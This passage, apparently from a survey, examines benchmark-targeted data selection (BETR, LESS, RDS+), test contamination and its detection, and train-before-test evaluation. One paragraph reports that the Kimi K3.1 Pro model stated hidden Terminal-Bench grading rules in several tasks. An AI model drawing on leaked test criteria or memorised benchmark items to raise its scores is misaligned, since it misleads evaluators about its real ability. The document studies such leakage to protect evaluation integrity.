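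The BETR experiments used two sets of target benchmarks. The core set has ten standard tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag and ARC-Easy. The other set has 39 tests, none of them in the core set. Selecting documents to suit the core set and then scoring on it is evaluation-aware selection. Selecting documents to suit the 39 tests and then scoring on the core set is evaluation-blind selection, because the tests used for the final score had no part in choosing the documents.

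Evaluation-aware selection saved a lot of compute. When BETR targeted the core set on the web collection used in DataComp-LM, it reached the same core scores as the DCLM filter with 55% of the compute, and the same scores as unfiltered text with 21%. On Nemotron-CC, which also contains machine-rephrased text, it matched the DCLM filter with 40% of the compute. These estimates come from curves fitted to more than 500 models. The savings varied by benchmark. On Nemotron-CC, unfiltered text needed about ten times as much compute as BETR to reach the same score on ARC-Easy, but less than twice as much on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to. The researchers suggest that selection helps most when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in particular documents, as facts about science are, and less when the skill can be learned from almost any text.

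### What the targeted model lost

The researchers then trained models with seven billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens and scored each one on both sets of benchmarks. The table gives the averages for the DataComp-LM web collection.

| Selection of the training data | Ten core benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| BETR aimed at the core set | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| BETR aimed at the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |
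| DCLM filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |

The data selected for the core set scores highest on that set, 1.7 points above the DCLM filter, but lowest on the other benchmarks, where it trails the DCLM filter by 2.1 points. The ranking was the same on Nemotron-CC.

The right-hand column should be read with some caution. The researchers selected data to suit all the available questions in the 39 benchmarks, so the score of 46.4 comes from questions the selection had already used. The 39 benchmarks also come from the DataComp-LM project's own collection of tests, and the trials that produced the DCLM filter probably involved some of them. Both datasets that scored higher than the data aimed at the core set may therefore have had an advantage. Even so, anyone who saw only the left-hand column would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the right-hand one.

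Selecting data for a single benchmark has a far stronger effect, as the earlier comparison of HellaSwag and MMLU suggested. In that experiment, which used 140 billion tokens per model, the model trained on data selected for HellaSwag did barely better than guessing on MMLU. On PIQA, which tests everyday physical reasoning, it scored 82.0, almost as good as the 82.6 from data selected for PIQA itself. But on TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, it scored 15.6, against 48.8 from data selected for TriviaQA. Its average over the ten core benchmarks was 54.1, below the 56.0 from unfiltered text. Selecting data for all ten together gave an average of 62.3 and a HellaSwag score of 59.9, against 61.5 from the narrower data. A developer who judged the data by HellaSwag alone would therefore have gained 1.6 points on that benchmark over the broader selection, but lost about 20 on MMLU.

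The researchers see this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. The targeted model really is better at the ten core tests. But people care about those scores mainly because they expect a model that does well on the tests to do well on other tasks too, and selecting data for the ten tests makes the scores a worse guide to performance on other tasks.

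The methods' choices don't support the idea that they are all finding the same body of good text. The top tenths chosen by the three methods in the table had only 19% of their documents in common. The DCLM filter shared 32% of its documents with the version of BETR aimed at the 39 benchmarks, and the two produced models with nearly the same scores. The two versions of BETR had more in common, at 47%, but produced models with different strengths.

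### Clean data can still fit the test

The researchers took precautions against contamination, which would have occurred if BETR had selected web pages containing the test questions. Benchmarks usually come with a training split, which developers may use freely, and a test split for the final score. For the core set of benchmarks, BETR used questions only from the training splits, except for one benchmark that had no training split and had to be divided. The researchers also removed web text that overlapped with the test questions.

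They then dropped each precaution to see how much it mattered. The core average was 62.4 when they aimed BETR at the test questions and 62.3 when they aimed it at the training questions. It was 62.5 without decontamination and 62.3 with it. If leaked answers had caused the gains, both changes should have raised the scores noticeably.

This clears BETR of cheating in the usual sense. It also means that the usual check for contamination, though worth doing, can't show whether someone chose the data to suit the test. A benchmark's training and test questions have the same authors, format and range of subjects, so text that resembles one set resembles the other. A search for test questions in the selected data would find very little, even though the data would fit the benchmark closely.

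### Aiming at many benchmarks

Defenders of targeting can point to the middle row of the table. Data aimed at the 39 benchmarks did as well on the unseen core set as data chosen by the DCLM filter, and on Nemotron-CC it did slightly better (66.6 against 65.9). Each benchmark exists because somebody judged its task worth doing, so text that helps with many different benchmarks should be widely useful.

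The researchers tested this by adding the 39 benchmarks one after another, in two random orders. The score on the core set did not improve between one and five benchmarks, but rose fairly steadily after that. They also gave BETR collections of text that people often regard as good as targets. In these smaller runs, the core average was 55.9 for English Wikipedia, about the same as for unfiltered text, and 52.3 for code from GitHub. The DataComp-LM pair of example sets gave 60.2, and the 39 benchmarks gave 60.9. A varied set of targets thus seems to provide much of what people want from "general quality", and others can inspect those targets.

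Both sets consist of standard English-language tests, so the unseen core benchmarks were still similar to the ones used for selection. A good result on ten such tests doesn't show that the data would help someone draft a letter. The selection also wasn't completely blind to the core benchmarks, because the researchers chose the embedding model and the scoring rule by their effect on the core average, and apparently used the same settings for both versions of BETR. However, a few such choices pass on much less information about the benchmarks than thousands of sample questions would. The study didn't check whether the gains remain after instruction tuning.

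### Choosing instruction data from a few sample tasks

Developers often select instruction data solely to make a model good at one thing. They start with a large mixed pool of instructions and usually choose from it using a small set of sample tasks, sometimes fewer than ten.

LESS, a method that Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, introduced, estimates how much each training example would help with the sample tasks. It uses the first term of the expansion that explained why the learning rate can reverse a ranking, but applies it to single examples. Let x be a candidate from the pool, z a sample task with its correct answer, ℓ the model's prediction error and θ its parameters. If the model takes one training step on x with learning rate η, the error on z falls by about

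η ∇ℓ(z; θ) · ∇ℓ(x; θ)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient. The product is large when learning x and learning z would move the parameters in similar directions.

Xia and colleagues changed this formula in two ways. Gradients from short answers tend to be larger, so the plain product favours short examples. Suppose the gradient of the sample task is (1, 0), that of a one-word answer is (3, 4) and that of a long answer is (1, 0). The products are 3 and 1, although the long answer points in exactly the right direction. Cosine similarity ignores size and compares only direction, which gives 0.6 and 1. The other change allows for Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models, which adjusts the raw gradient before each step. The result is

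Inf(x, z) = Σᵢ ηᵢ cos(∇ℓ(z; θᵢ), Γ(x; θᵢ))

Here Γ is the adjusted step that Adam would take for x, and the sum runs over several saved versions of the model. The developer gets these versions by first training the model for four passes on a random 5% of the pool. LESS then compresses the gradients so that they take up little space, compares every candidate with the sample tasks and keeps the top 5%.

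In one case, the sample task was a question in Bengali about a given passage. Methods that compare wording picked Bengali texts for quite different tasks, such as detecting hate speech, while LESS picked an English example that also required finding an answer in a passage. Xia and colleagues found that training on the 5% of examples LESS selected from a pool of about 270,000 beat training on a random 5% on all three target benchmarks with each of three models. It also often beat training on the whole pool, doing so on all three benchmarks with Mistral 7B but on only one with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

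Computing a gradient for every candidate takes a lot of computation. In *Train on Validation (ToV)*, Jain, Montanari and Sasoglu (2025) noticed that the product of the two gradients stays the same if x and z change places. So one can train briefly on the sample tasks and see which candidates the model then predicts differently, instead of measuring how training on each candidate would affect the sample tasks. This takes one short training run and two passes over the pool. In most of their experiments, the selected data led to lower prediction error on the target than data chosen by LESS, although they used 1,024 sample tasks, far more than LESS requires.

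*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes RDS+, a method that needs no gradients. It takes the numbers in the model's last layer as the model processes an example, averages them with weights that depend on position, and compares the results by cosine similarity. It then goes through the sample tasks in turn, taking the nearest unused candidate for each, until it has enough data. Xia and colleagues had tried a simpler version, which did worse than random selection on all three of their targets.

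### Whether the selected data wins on its own target

Targeted selection only has to produce data that beats a random sample on the task it was chosen for. Ivison and colleagues selected 10,000 examples separately for each of seven benchmarks. From a pool of 200,000, the selection methods RDS+ and LESS averaged 46.4 and 44.2, compared with 42.2 for a random sample balanced across sources. On the coding benchmark, LESS scored 19.6, below the 27.9 for random selection. From the full pool of 5.8 million, which was too large for them to run LESS on, RDS+ averaged 50.5 and beat random selection on all seven benchmarks. About two-thirds of its lead over the balanced random sample came from a set of school maths problems and a test of chat answers. On MMLU and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, it beat the better of two random samples by less than a point.

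Later tests by other researchers are less favourable. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) separated how a method represents examples from how it picks them, which earlier studies had varied together. They kept the picking rule fixed, selected between 500 and 10,000 examples for each of five targets, and trained Llama 2 three times on each selection. The representation from LESS gave the best scores on three targets and that from RDS+ on one. On the fifth, a coding test, random selection was competitive at larger sizes. The advantage over random data generally shrank as the selections grew, as expected, because a larger selection from the same pool has to include less relevant examples. On some tasks, even the best methods did no better than the model without further training. The order of the methods also changed when the researchers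 switched to another pool.

They also sorted the pool into ten layers by distance from the sample tasks and trained a model on 500 examples from each layer. With LESS, nearer layers reliably gave lower prediction error on the sample tasks. With RDS+, distance had hardly any relation to error, and for one target the farthest layer gave the lowest error. But lower error did not always mean more correct answers. In the nearest layer, an ordinary embedding model gave higher test scores than LESS on four of the five targets, despite much higher prediction error. Xia and colleagues had warned that prediction error and test scores can diverge after instruction tuning. A method that minimises prediction error on sample tasks therefore optimises a proxy for the benchmark score, which is itself a proxy for what users need.

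The methods have also had trouble with long worked reasoning. In *DeGMatch*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) selected 10,000 solutions from a pool of 93,000 for each of several maths benchmarks, using 50 sample problems per benchmark. They compared the results with those from random selection and from taking the longest solutions.

| Selection method | Average on eight maths benchmarks | Training tokens per pass (millions) |
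|---|---|---|
| Random | 55.0 | 60 |
| LESS | 57.0 | 71 |
| RDS+ | 58.2 | 85 |
| Longest solutions | 58.7 | 142 |
| DeGMatch | 60.7 | 87 |

LESS and RDS+ beat random selection, but neither beat a rule that ignores the target, though that rule used about twice as much text as either of them. Outside mathematics, RDS+ scored nearly six points higher than random selection on a set of physics and chemistry problems, but slightly lower on another science test and on both coding tests.

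Lee and colleagues found a likely reason why LESS does poorly here. The gradients of long solutions differ mainly along a few directions that have little to do with the target, so LESS tends to produce similar rankings whichever sample tasks it is given. Their method, DeGMatch, first narrows the pool to problems on related subjects, then removes these directions before comparing gradients. It had the highest average on the maths benchmarks and was best or equal best on the four science and coding tests.

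Selecting data is even harder when the pool is weak. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction*, drew about 55,000 examples from a pool that a language model had rated poor, and averaged the results over five benchmarks. With Mistral, LESS scored 49.7, random selection 48.3 and RDS+ 45.3. With Llama 3.1, the scores were 56.8, 54.7 and 50.8. A second version of RDS+ scored just below random selection with Mistral and just above it with Llama. Most of these scores come from single runs, and when Yang and colleagues trained Mistral twice on the full source data with different seeds, the two MMLU scores were about 15 points apart. The 1.4-point lead of LESS over random selection with Mistral is therefore not evidence that LESS selects better data.

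These tests suggest that targeting often helps, mostly when the selection is small and the pool is large and varied. But choosing data by a benchmark's sample tasks doesn't guarantee a better score even on that benchmark, so developers need to compare the selected data with a random sample of the same size.

### Specialisation or circular evaluation

Suppose an insurance company wants a model to sort claims. It takes 50 past claims as sample tasks, selects training data with LESS, and scores the model on 500 other claims. This is legitimate specialisation because the claims represent the work the model will do, the test uses fresh cases, and the company concludes only that the data suits this work. If the model gets worse at unrelated tasks, such as writing poetry, that doesn't matter to the company.

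The same holds for research on selection methods. When Xia and colleagues select data with a few MMLU questions and report the score on other MMLU questions, they are testing whether LESS can select data for a given target, so it is right to measure performance on that target. Nayak and colleagues show where such a test can mislead, using a mathematical bound that rests on assumptions much simpler than real language models. Selection can reduce the bound's term for the distance between the selected data and the sample tasks, but not its term for the distance between the sample tasks and the real target. If next year's claims differ from last year's, the company will get data that suits last year's.

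Selection becomes circular evaluation when the developer offers the score on the target benchmark as proof that the data is good in general. Suppose someone published the core-set version of BETR as "high-quality web text" and cited its score of 66.5 against 64.8 for the DCLM filter. Both scores would be correct and the test questions would be fresh, but the comparison would still favour the dataset chosen to suit those ten benchmarks. Using separate questions removes the advantage of having seen particular items, but not the advantage of having known which benchmarks would be used.

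The harm can be larger with instruction data. Ivison and colleagues selected data using questions from Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat requests, and scored the models on seven other benchmarks. This worked well with their first pool of data, where the average score was 50.4, almost the same as when they selected data using sample tasks from the seven benchmarks themselves. With a newer pool and Llama 3.1, the Arena Hard selection would have looked like their best dataset if judged by chat benchmarks alone, because it scored highest on AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, with 84.5 against 72.4 for a balanced random sample. But its average over the seven benchmarks was 67.3, against 74.7 for the random sample, and its score on SQuAD, a test of finding answers in a passage, fell from 87.4 to 66.3.

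## Finding test questions in the training data

Contamination means that a benchmark's questions, exact or reworded, are in the training data, so a model can score well by remembering the answers. This is a cruder problem than data that closely suits a benchmark but contains none of its questions. Contamination makes comparisons between models unfair. It does more damage when researchers use the scores to judge data, because the dataset that contains the test questions then looks like the best one.

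Suppose two instruction datasets of 50,000 examples teach a model equally well, and a model trained on either would answer 60% of a 500-question benchmark correctly. One of them also contains 50 of the test questions with their answers, which make up 0.1% of its examples. If the model remembers all 50, it gains the 20 it would otherwise have got wrong, and its score rises to 64%. Repeating the training with other random seeds won't expose the leak, because it raises the score every time. Keeping everything except the data the same won't expose it either, because the difference in scores does come from the data.

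The team will keep the dataset that scored 64 and may publish it with that score. Other researchers looking for good material will then build on it, perhaps by adding it to a larger collection or having a language model reword its questions. Their datasets will score well too, and the leak will be harder to find.

### Tracing where a dataset came from

Most makers of instruction data build on older collections by merging them, rewording their questions or having a stronger model write new answers. *OpenDataArena* mapped these links between datasets as a graph, with an arrow to each dataset from every dataset its makers used.

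To build the graph, a program first checks that a dataset exists on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing datasets, and that it appeared in 2020 or later. Language-model agents then read the dataset's description and the papers, code repositories and blog posts it refers to. They identify the datasets used to make it, leaving out any that its makers mention only as tests or comparisons. For each source, they record how it was used, the passage that supports the link and a level of confidence. Another agent merges duplicate names and discards contradictory records, and people check the doubtful links. The program then repeats these steps for each source, and for that source's own sources.

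The project started with 70 datasets near the top of its leaderboards and, by tracing their sources, arrived at 411 datasets with 941 links between them. In mathematics, the chains of sources average about five steps, and the longest has eleven. MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, was used as a source for other datasets 16 times, and GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems, 13 times. AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled, the dataset that gave both Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 their best maths scores, has 19 direct sources and hundreds of more distant ones, so its makers could hardly have inspected them all.

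Some training datasets can be traced back to test sets. Big-Math-RL-Verified draws directly on Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad problems, and DeepCoder-Preview includes version 5 of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming-contest problems. *OpenDataArena* uses both benchmarks to score datasets, so a dataset derived from Big-Math-RL-Verified or DeepCoder-Preview could rank higher partly because of leaked questions. *OpenDataArena* warns that contaminated datasets often serve as "high-quality" seeds for new ones, whose users don't know that they contain leaked questions.

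The graph depends on documentation, so it misses any source that the makers didn't disclose. It also can't show which questions from a source remained after later filtering. The project traced only highly ranked datasets, so it can't show whether leaks are more common in those than in other datasets, though one would expect them to be.

### Training questions and test questions

A link to GSM8K or MATH is not in itself evidence of contamination, because both benchmarks have a training split that developers may use. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* that OpenAI disclosed training GPT-4 on the training splits of both. They accept the practice but want developers to document it, because a model trained on GSM8K's training questions has an advantage on the test questions over one that wasn't. Likewise, a dataset that includes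 the training split is targeted at the benchmark, and this should be reported with its score.

When the training data is secret, the model's predictions may still provide evidence of what it contained. Xu and colleagues cut off benchmark examples at several points and tested whether 31 open models could predict the next five tokens exactly. They then repeated the test with versions reworded by ChatGPT. In their illustration, a model predicts 38.47% of the sequences correctly in the original training questions and 21.52% in the reworded ones, a relative drop of 44%. General maths ability can't easily explain such a gap.

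They then compared the drop on the training split with the drop on the test split. A much larger drop on the training split suggests that the model trained on it, and about half of the models showed signs of this. If the two drops are similar, the model may have seen both splits or neither, and the comparison can't show which. Individual examples gave more direct evidence. Qwen-1.8B, a small model from Alibaba, predicted every sampled sequence correctly in 223 training examples from GSM8K, 67 training examples from MATH, and 25 test examples from MATH.

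### How test questions get in

Exact copies of test questions can enter training data by accident. SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix real bugs in public software projects, and many AI developers train on those projects' code and fixes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons: every leading model tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, and 59.4% of 138 audited problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions.

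A German research consortium released Soofi S, an open German-English model, in July 2026. The model's training data included QA-base, a small dataset that was supposed to contain reworded questions from the training splits of 25 benchmarks. Soon after the release, outsiders found that QA-base also contained reworded test questions from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science, in English and in machine-translated German. Some came from GPQA Diamond, a subset on which the consortium had evaluated the model.

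Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, confirmed the leak and traced its cause. GPQA has no training split. All its questions are in a single split labelled "train", Hugging Face's default, and the program that assembled QA-base relied on that label. The same mistake added three other benchmarks to QA-base, none of which the consortium had used to evaluate the model.

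The leak affected a judgement about training data, because the consortium compares Soofi S with Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, to find out what its own data mixture contributed. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reported at the time that the mixture was credited with a gain of 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond in the original comparison. How much of that gain came from the leak is unknown, because the consortium has reported no training run without the leaked questions.

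The scores had shown no sign of the problem. During the phase of training that included QA-base, the score on GPQA Diamond rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4, while the score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, rose by 18.3 points. QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data in that phase, and the GPQA questions were only part of QA-base. Droste and colleagues conclude that a small amount of reworded test material can raise a score so slowly that the rise looks like ordinary learning.

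The consortium removed GPQA from its results and withdrew a group of supposedly held-out tests that had contained it. It now checks every source against a list of splits from the original publications and searches the final mixture for word sequences from its tests. Checking against the list would have prevented the error, which the search would probably have missed.

Test questions can also enter the training data through synthetic data. A developer may give a language model some benchmark questions as seeds and ask for more of the same kind. This is benchmark targeting if the seeds come from the training split, but if they come from the test split, some of the new questions may be test questions with the names changed. It is less clear how to classify a question in which the numbers have changed too. The original answer no longer fits, but a model trained on the altered question has still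 practised the method needed for the original.

### Why rewording defeats a text search

The usual way to find test questions in training data is to search for shared n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words or tokens. Take the question "A farmer has 12 cows and buys 5 more. How many cows does he have now?" It has 16 words and therefore twelve 5-grams, the first two of which are "a farmer has 12 cows" and "farmer has 12 cows and". If someone copies the question but changes "farmer" to "shepherd", only those two 5-grams change. The other ten still match, so the search will find the copy.

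Suppose the training data contains "Someone who owned 12 cows got another 5. What is the size of the herd?" This is the same problem with the same answer, but the longest sequence it shares with the original is "12 cows". A search for shared 5-grams would miss it, while a search for shared 2-grams would find it along with every other text that contains "how many". A German translation would share almost nothing with the original except the numbers.

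The choice of text to compare also matters. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026) screened their fine-tuning data against their test sets before training. They compared the complete instructions for tasks that an agent performs on the command line, but only the problems for maths benchmarks. Leaving out the maths answers is sensible, since an answer such as "12" would match a lot of unrelated text.

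Xu and colleagues, citing work from 2023, warned that developers might have reworded or reformatted benchmark questions before training on them. They suggested looser measures of overlap, such as the number of edits needed to turn one text into the other. These measures help with lightly reworded questions but not with questions rewritten from scratch.

A search by meaning can find more matches. The embedding models that BETR uses to find web pages similar to benchmark questions can also find the training examples closest to each test question, and some of these models work across languages. A person or an LLM judge then has to read each pair and decide whether the two are the same question. This is slow, and the search will turn up many questions from the training split that resemble test questions for innocent reasons.

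### Letting a base model write past its answer

Researchers usually test a base model by showing it a few solved examples followed by a new question. After answering, the model tends to write another question in the same style, which the testing software normally cuts off. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) let four public base models keep writing and compared the extra questions with the rest of the test set.

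A test question counted as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, all its answer options or accompanying text, and the correct answer together. Differences in capitalization and spacing didn't matter, but a reworded question didn't count. For programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, not just write another program that worked equally well. Questions already in the prompt were excluded.

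ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, wrote out 96.3% of HumanEval, 80.1% of GSM8K and 34.6% of GPQA's main set. It often gave the questions in their original order, and it reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one programming problem. After answering one question from OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, it wrote 15 more, 14 of which completely matched test questions. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base wrote out 73.8% of HumanEval. The figures for the other two models were below 10%.

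Qin and colleagues don't treat matches on WinoGrande as evidence of a leak. The benchmark consists of paired sentences that differ in a single word and have opposite answers, so a model given one can often write the other. All four models produced between 12% and 15% of it, including the two that reproduced little else.

They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked question wrong and leaving the total number of questions unchanged.

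| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. But the new average doesn't estimate what the model could do without the leak, because it counts leaked questions as wrong even if the model might have solved them anyway. On GSM8K, ERNIE's score drops from 91.21 to 17.21. With 80.1% of the questions marked wrong, the highest possible score was 19.9, so the model answered about 86% of the remaining questions correctly. It may be good at school maths, or it may have memorised many of those questions too but didn't write them out. The recalculated score isn't enough to tell which, or to show that ERNIE is the weakest of the four.

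The strict rule also misses a lot. HumanEval+ uses the same programming problems as HumanEval, with more thorough tests and its own solutions. ERNIE wrote out 96.3% of HumanEval, but the rule counted only 6.1% of HumanEval+ as leaked. Anyone who saw only the second figure would have thought the model nearly clean. The rule would also miss translated or reworded questions like those in QA-base. Qin and colleagues themselves warn that finding no matches doesn't prove that the training data was clean. A match also doesn't show whether a developer put the questions there on purpose.

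Grading rules can leak as well as questions. Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents, checks results with tests hidden from the agent. One task asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying the range of each voice. When Qin and colleagues prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, to list its instructions, the model included all four ranges that the hidden test checks. Vocal ranges are fairly standard in choral music, so the model could have guessed them. Guessing less easily explains why it stated apparent hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks during normal work, while its predecessor did so in one. An automatic judge made these counts, and some of them may be wrong.

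### Data experiments on a contaminated base model

A dataset that contains no test questions can still get a misleading score if the base model was already trained on them. ERNIE scores 100 on HumanEval before any instruction tuning, so no dataset can raise its score there. A dataset might lower it, but the drop could mean only that the training disrupted the model's memorized answers.

The effect is less obvious when the base model has memorised answers but doesn't yet give them reliably. Suppose that 40 of a benchmark's 100 questions have leaked, and that the base model correctly answers 20 of these and 30 of the other 60, often failing because it doesn't answer in the expected form. After training on an instruction dataset that teaches the form, the model gets all 40 leaked questions and 33 of the others right, for a score of 73. After training instead on a dataset that teaches the subject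 but not the form, it gets 20 leaked questions and 42 of the others right, for a score of 62. The first dataset scores 11 points higher, although the second improved the model more on questions it had never seen.

Measuring the gain over the base model doesn't help, because the memorised answers appear only after training and so count towards the gain. It is better to run the continuation test on the base model first and leave the leaked questions out when comparing the datasets. If too few questions remain, as with ERNIE on HumanEval, the team needs another benchmark or another base model.

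### The order of checks for a new dataset

A team should start with the checks that take the least work, and run all but the last before anyone sees the scores, because a team that already has a favourite dataset will find reasons to excuse a few matches.

1. List every benchmark that will help to judge the data, and establish which of its files contain test questions. Hugging Face publishes such a list for screening post-training data, with the subset and column to compare. A split labelled "train" may still be the test.

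2. Trace the dataset's sources as far back as the documentation goes, and find out which split of each benchmark its makers used. This can reveal a leak that later rewording has hidden from a text search.

3. Search the whole dataset for exact copies and shared n-grams, and read the matches. Some will be famous quotations or standard instructions that have nothing to do with the test.

4. Search by meaning for reworded questions, in every language that the dataset contains.

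5. Run the continuation test on the base model, so that its own leaks don't become part of the dataset's score.

6. Remove the leaked examples, train again and compare the scores. A second copy of the dataset, from which the team has removed the same number of similar but harmless examples, shows how much of any drop comes simply from having less data. The difference may turn out to be negligible, as it was when the BETR researchers left out decontamination.

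The team should also publish the dataset where its licences allow, since its own searches will miss some test questions. Outsiders could find the GPQA questions in QA-base only because the consortium had made the data public.

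## Telling better ability from better test-taking

Even a dataset that contains no test questions can raise a score without improving the ability the score is supposed to measure. To do well on MMLU, a model has to know the subject, but also read four lettered options and reply with one letter. On a maths benchmark, it has to put the final number in the place the scoring program extracts it from. When an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's answers) awards the points, a model can gain points by writing in a style the judge scores highly. Instruction data can teach these habits quickly, which is probably how 249 finance pairs roughly doubled Llama's finance average in DataPrep-Bench.

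A model can know a fact well before it can answer a test question about it. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026), a model became able to retrieve facts by completing sentences at 70,000 pretraining steps, by answering open questions at 85,000 and by answering multiple-choice questions at 99,000. At step 80,000, a multiple-choice test would have missed facts that the model could already supply at the end of a sentence.

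### Training on the test task

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) named this problem "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. The term means using knowledge about the evaluation tasks when training a model. It includes adding question-and-answer templates to the pretraining data and choosing a data mixture by its benchmark scores, so it covers all of benchmark targeting. They consider the practice acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and not malpractice. They object that some models have had much more of this preparation than others, and that comparing scores doesn't separate preparation from ability.

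They took 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters and scored them on MMLU and GSM8K. They split the models at November 2023, because around then developers began to mention practices such as putting instruction data into pretraining. To compare old and new models at equal compute, they fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy and C is its pretraining compute. r is the score from guessing, and c is the point where models start to beat that score. Beyond c, accuracy rises with slope α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage in accuracy. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

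They then trained every model on the same practice set, going through it three times, before testing it again. For MMLU the set was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training splits of other benchmarks, and for GSM8K it was about 600,000 worked maths problems. The older models, some of which had started at guessing level, improved a great deal, while the newer ones gained comparatively little. Afterwards θ was close to zero and no longer statistically significant on either benchmark. Larger models still did better than smaller ones, so the practice had not made all the models alike.

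Old and new models differ in many ways besides preparation, and this comparison alone can't rule the others out. Two further experiments strengthen the case for preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave some copies of older models a single pass through the practice data. The trained copies gained a slightly larger advantage than the newer models had, and it disappeared when all the copies received further practice. So preparation is enough to produce a gap of the observed size, and the correction can remove a gap known to come from preparation.

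The other experiment changed the form of the questions. ARC Challenge and HellaSwag normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model is not shown a list of options and the software checks which answer it assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format, but a large one appeared when the researchers rewrote the same questions in the style of MMLU, with lettered options. On MMLU itself, the advantage vanished when the questions were put in cloze format. Memorised test questions would not easily explain this pattern, since the content stayed the same. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but didn't necessarily know more.

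The researchers suspect that some "higher quality" pretraining collections also score well simply because they contain more text resembling the test tasks. Their example is DCLM, whose filter learned partly from instruction data. This remains a conjecture for DCLM, because they did not train models on it and a rival collection and then give both models the same practice. It fits the finding of Nait Saada and colleagues that such filters respond to something like style or subject.

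### Practice before testing

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) later turned the correction into a general method in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. Before testing a model on a benchmark, they trained it on that benchmark's own training split. With 61 models and 24 benchmarks, this made 1,464 trained models. For each one, they tried three learning rates and used separate validation questions to pick the best result.

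Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two benchmarks as the share of model pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without practice, the average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks agreed on about 76% of model pairs. With practice, it was 0.76, or about 88% of model pairs. The τ rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. NQ-Open, a set of factual questions without answer options, had looked like an outlier, with an average τ of 0.23 against the others. With practice, its average rose to 0.74.

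Zhang and colleagues say that the usual test measures a model's performance, while a test after practice measures its potential. They recommend testing after practice when choosing a model to adapt further. They also found that base models' prediction error on recent text, measured before any practice, correlated well with their benchmark rankings afterwards (τ = 0.78). The new rankings must therefore partly reflect differences that existed before the practice.

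Greater agreement doesn't prove that the new rankings are more accurate, though. After practice, a single factor accounts for 86% of the variation in scores, up from 70%, and this factor rises with pretraining compute. Suppose one model is better at maths and another at reading. If practice brings each up to standard in its weaker subject, the rankings will agree more because practice has removed a real difference between the models.

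The choice of practice data is another difficulty. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small maths model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 differed by more than 16 points depending on which dataset was used. Practice meant to make a comparison fair could therefore introduce a larger difference than the one being studied.

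Their alternative uses reinforcement learning, in which a model makes its own attempts and training reinforces those that earn a reward. The model first practises on a single problem with a known answer, which mostly teaches it the expected form. It then makes several attempts at each benchmark question without seeing the answer, and earns a reward for those that agree with its most common result. Because practising on test questions could inflate scores, Wang and Heckel also let models practise on one half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

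They applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a range of models that other groups had made by training it further. In published results, these descendants led the base model by 27 points on average. After all the models had been given practice, the lead almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of its descendants. The 27 points come from the original papers, so some of the gap may reflect different testing procedures, but it is probably too large for that to be the whole explanation. One descendant, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept a consistent advantage. It had been trained on the worked solutions of a much stronger model.

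This is close to a comparison of datasets, because the models share a base and differ in their further training. But they also differ in training method, so we can't credit the result to the data alone. The result suggests that many reported gains in reasoning came mainly from familiarity with the tests, and that data from a strong teacher can add something that practice doesn't.

A shared practice stage might also change developers' incentives. *Leaderboard Incentives* analyses benchmarks as a game between developers. It finds that under present rules the game has no Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. It proves that if models are tuned before the test, then under mild conditions the game has exactly one equilibrium, which ranks the models by their underlying quality. The proof is about competing model developers. A team choosing between datasets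 may have no competitor, but the practice stage also reduces what it gains from data that merely teaches the format.

### Giving every dataset the same practice

When datasets are compared, the practice comes after the training on the dataset. In the notation used so far, the corrected score is

Q_P(D) = Perf(train(train(f0, D), P), T)

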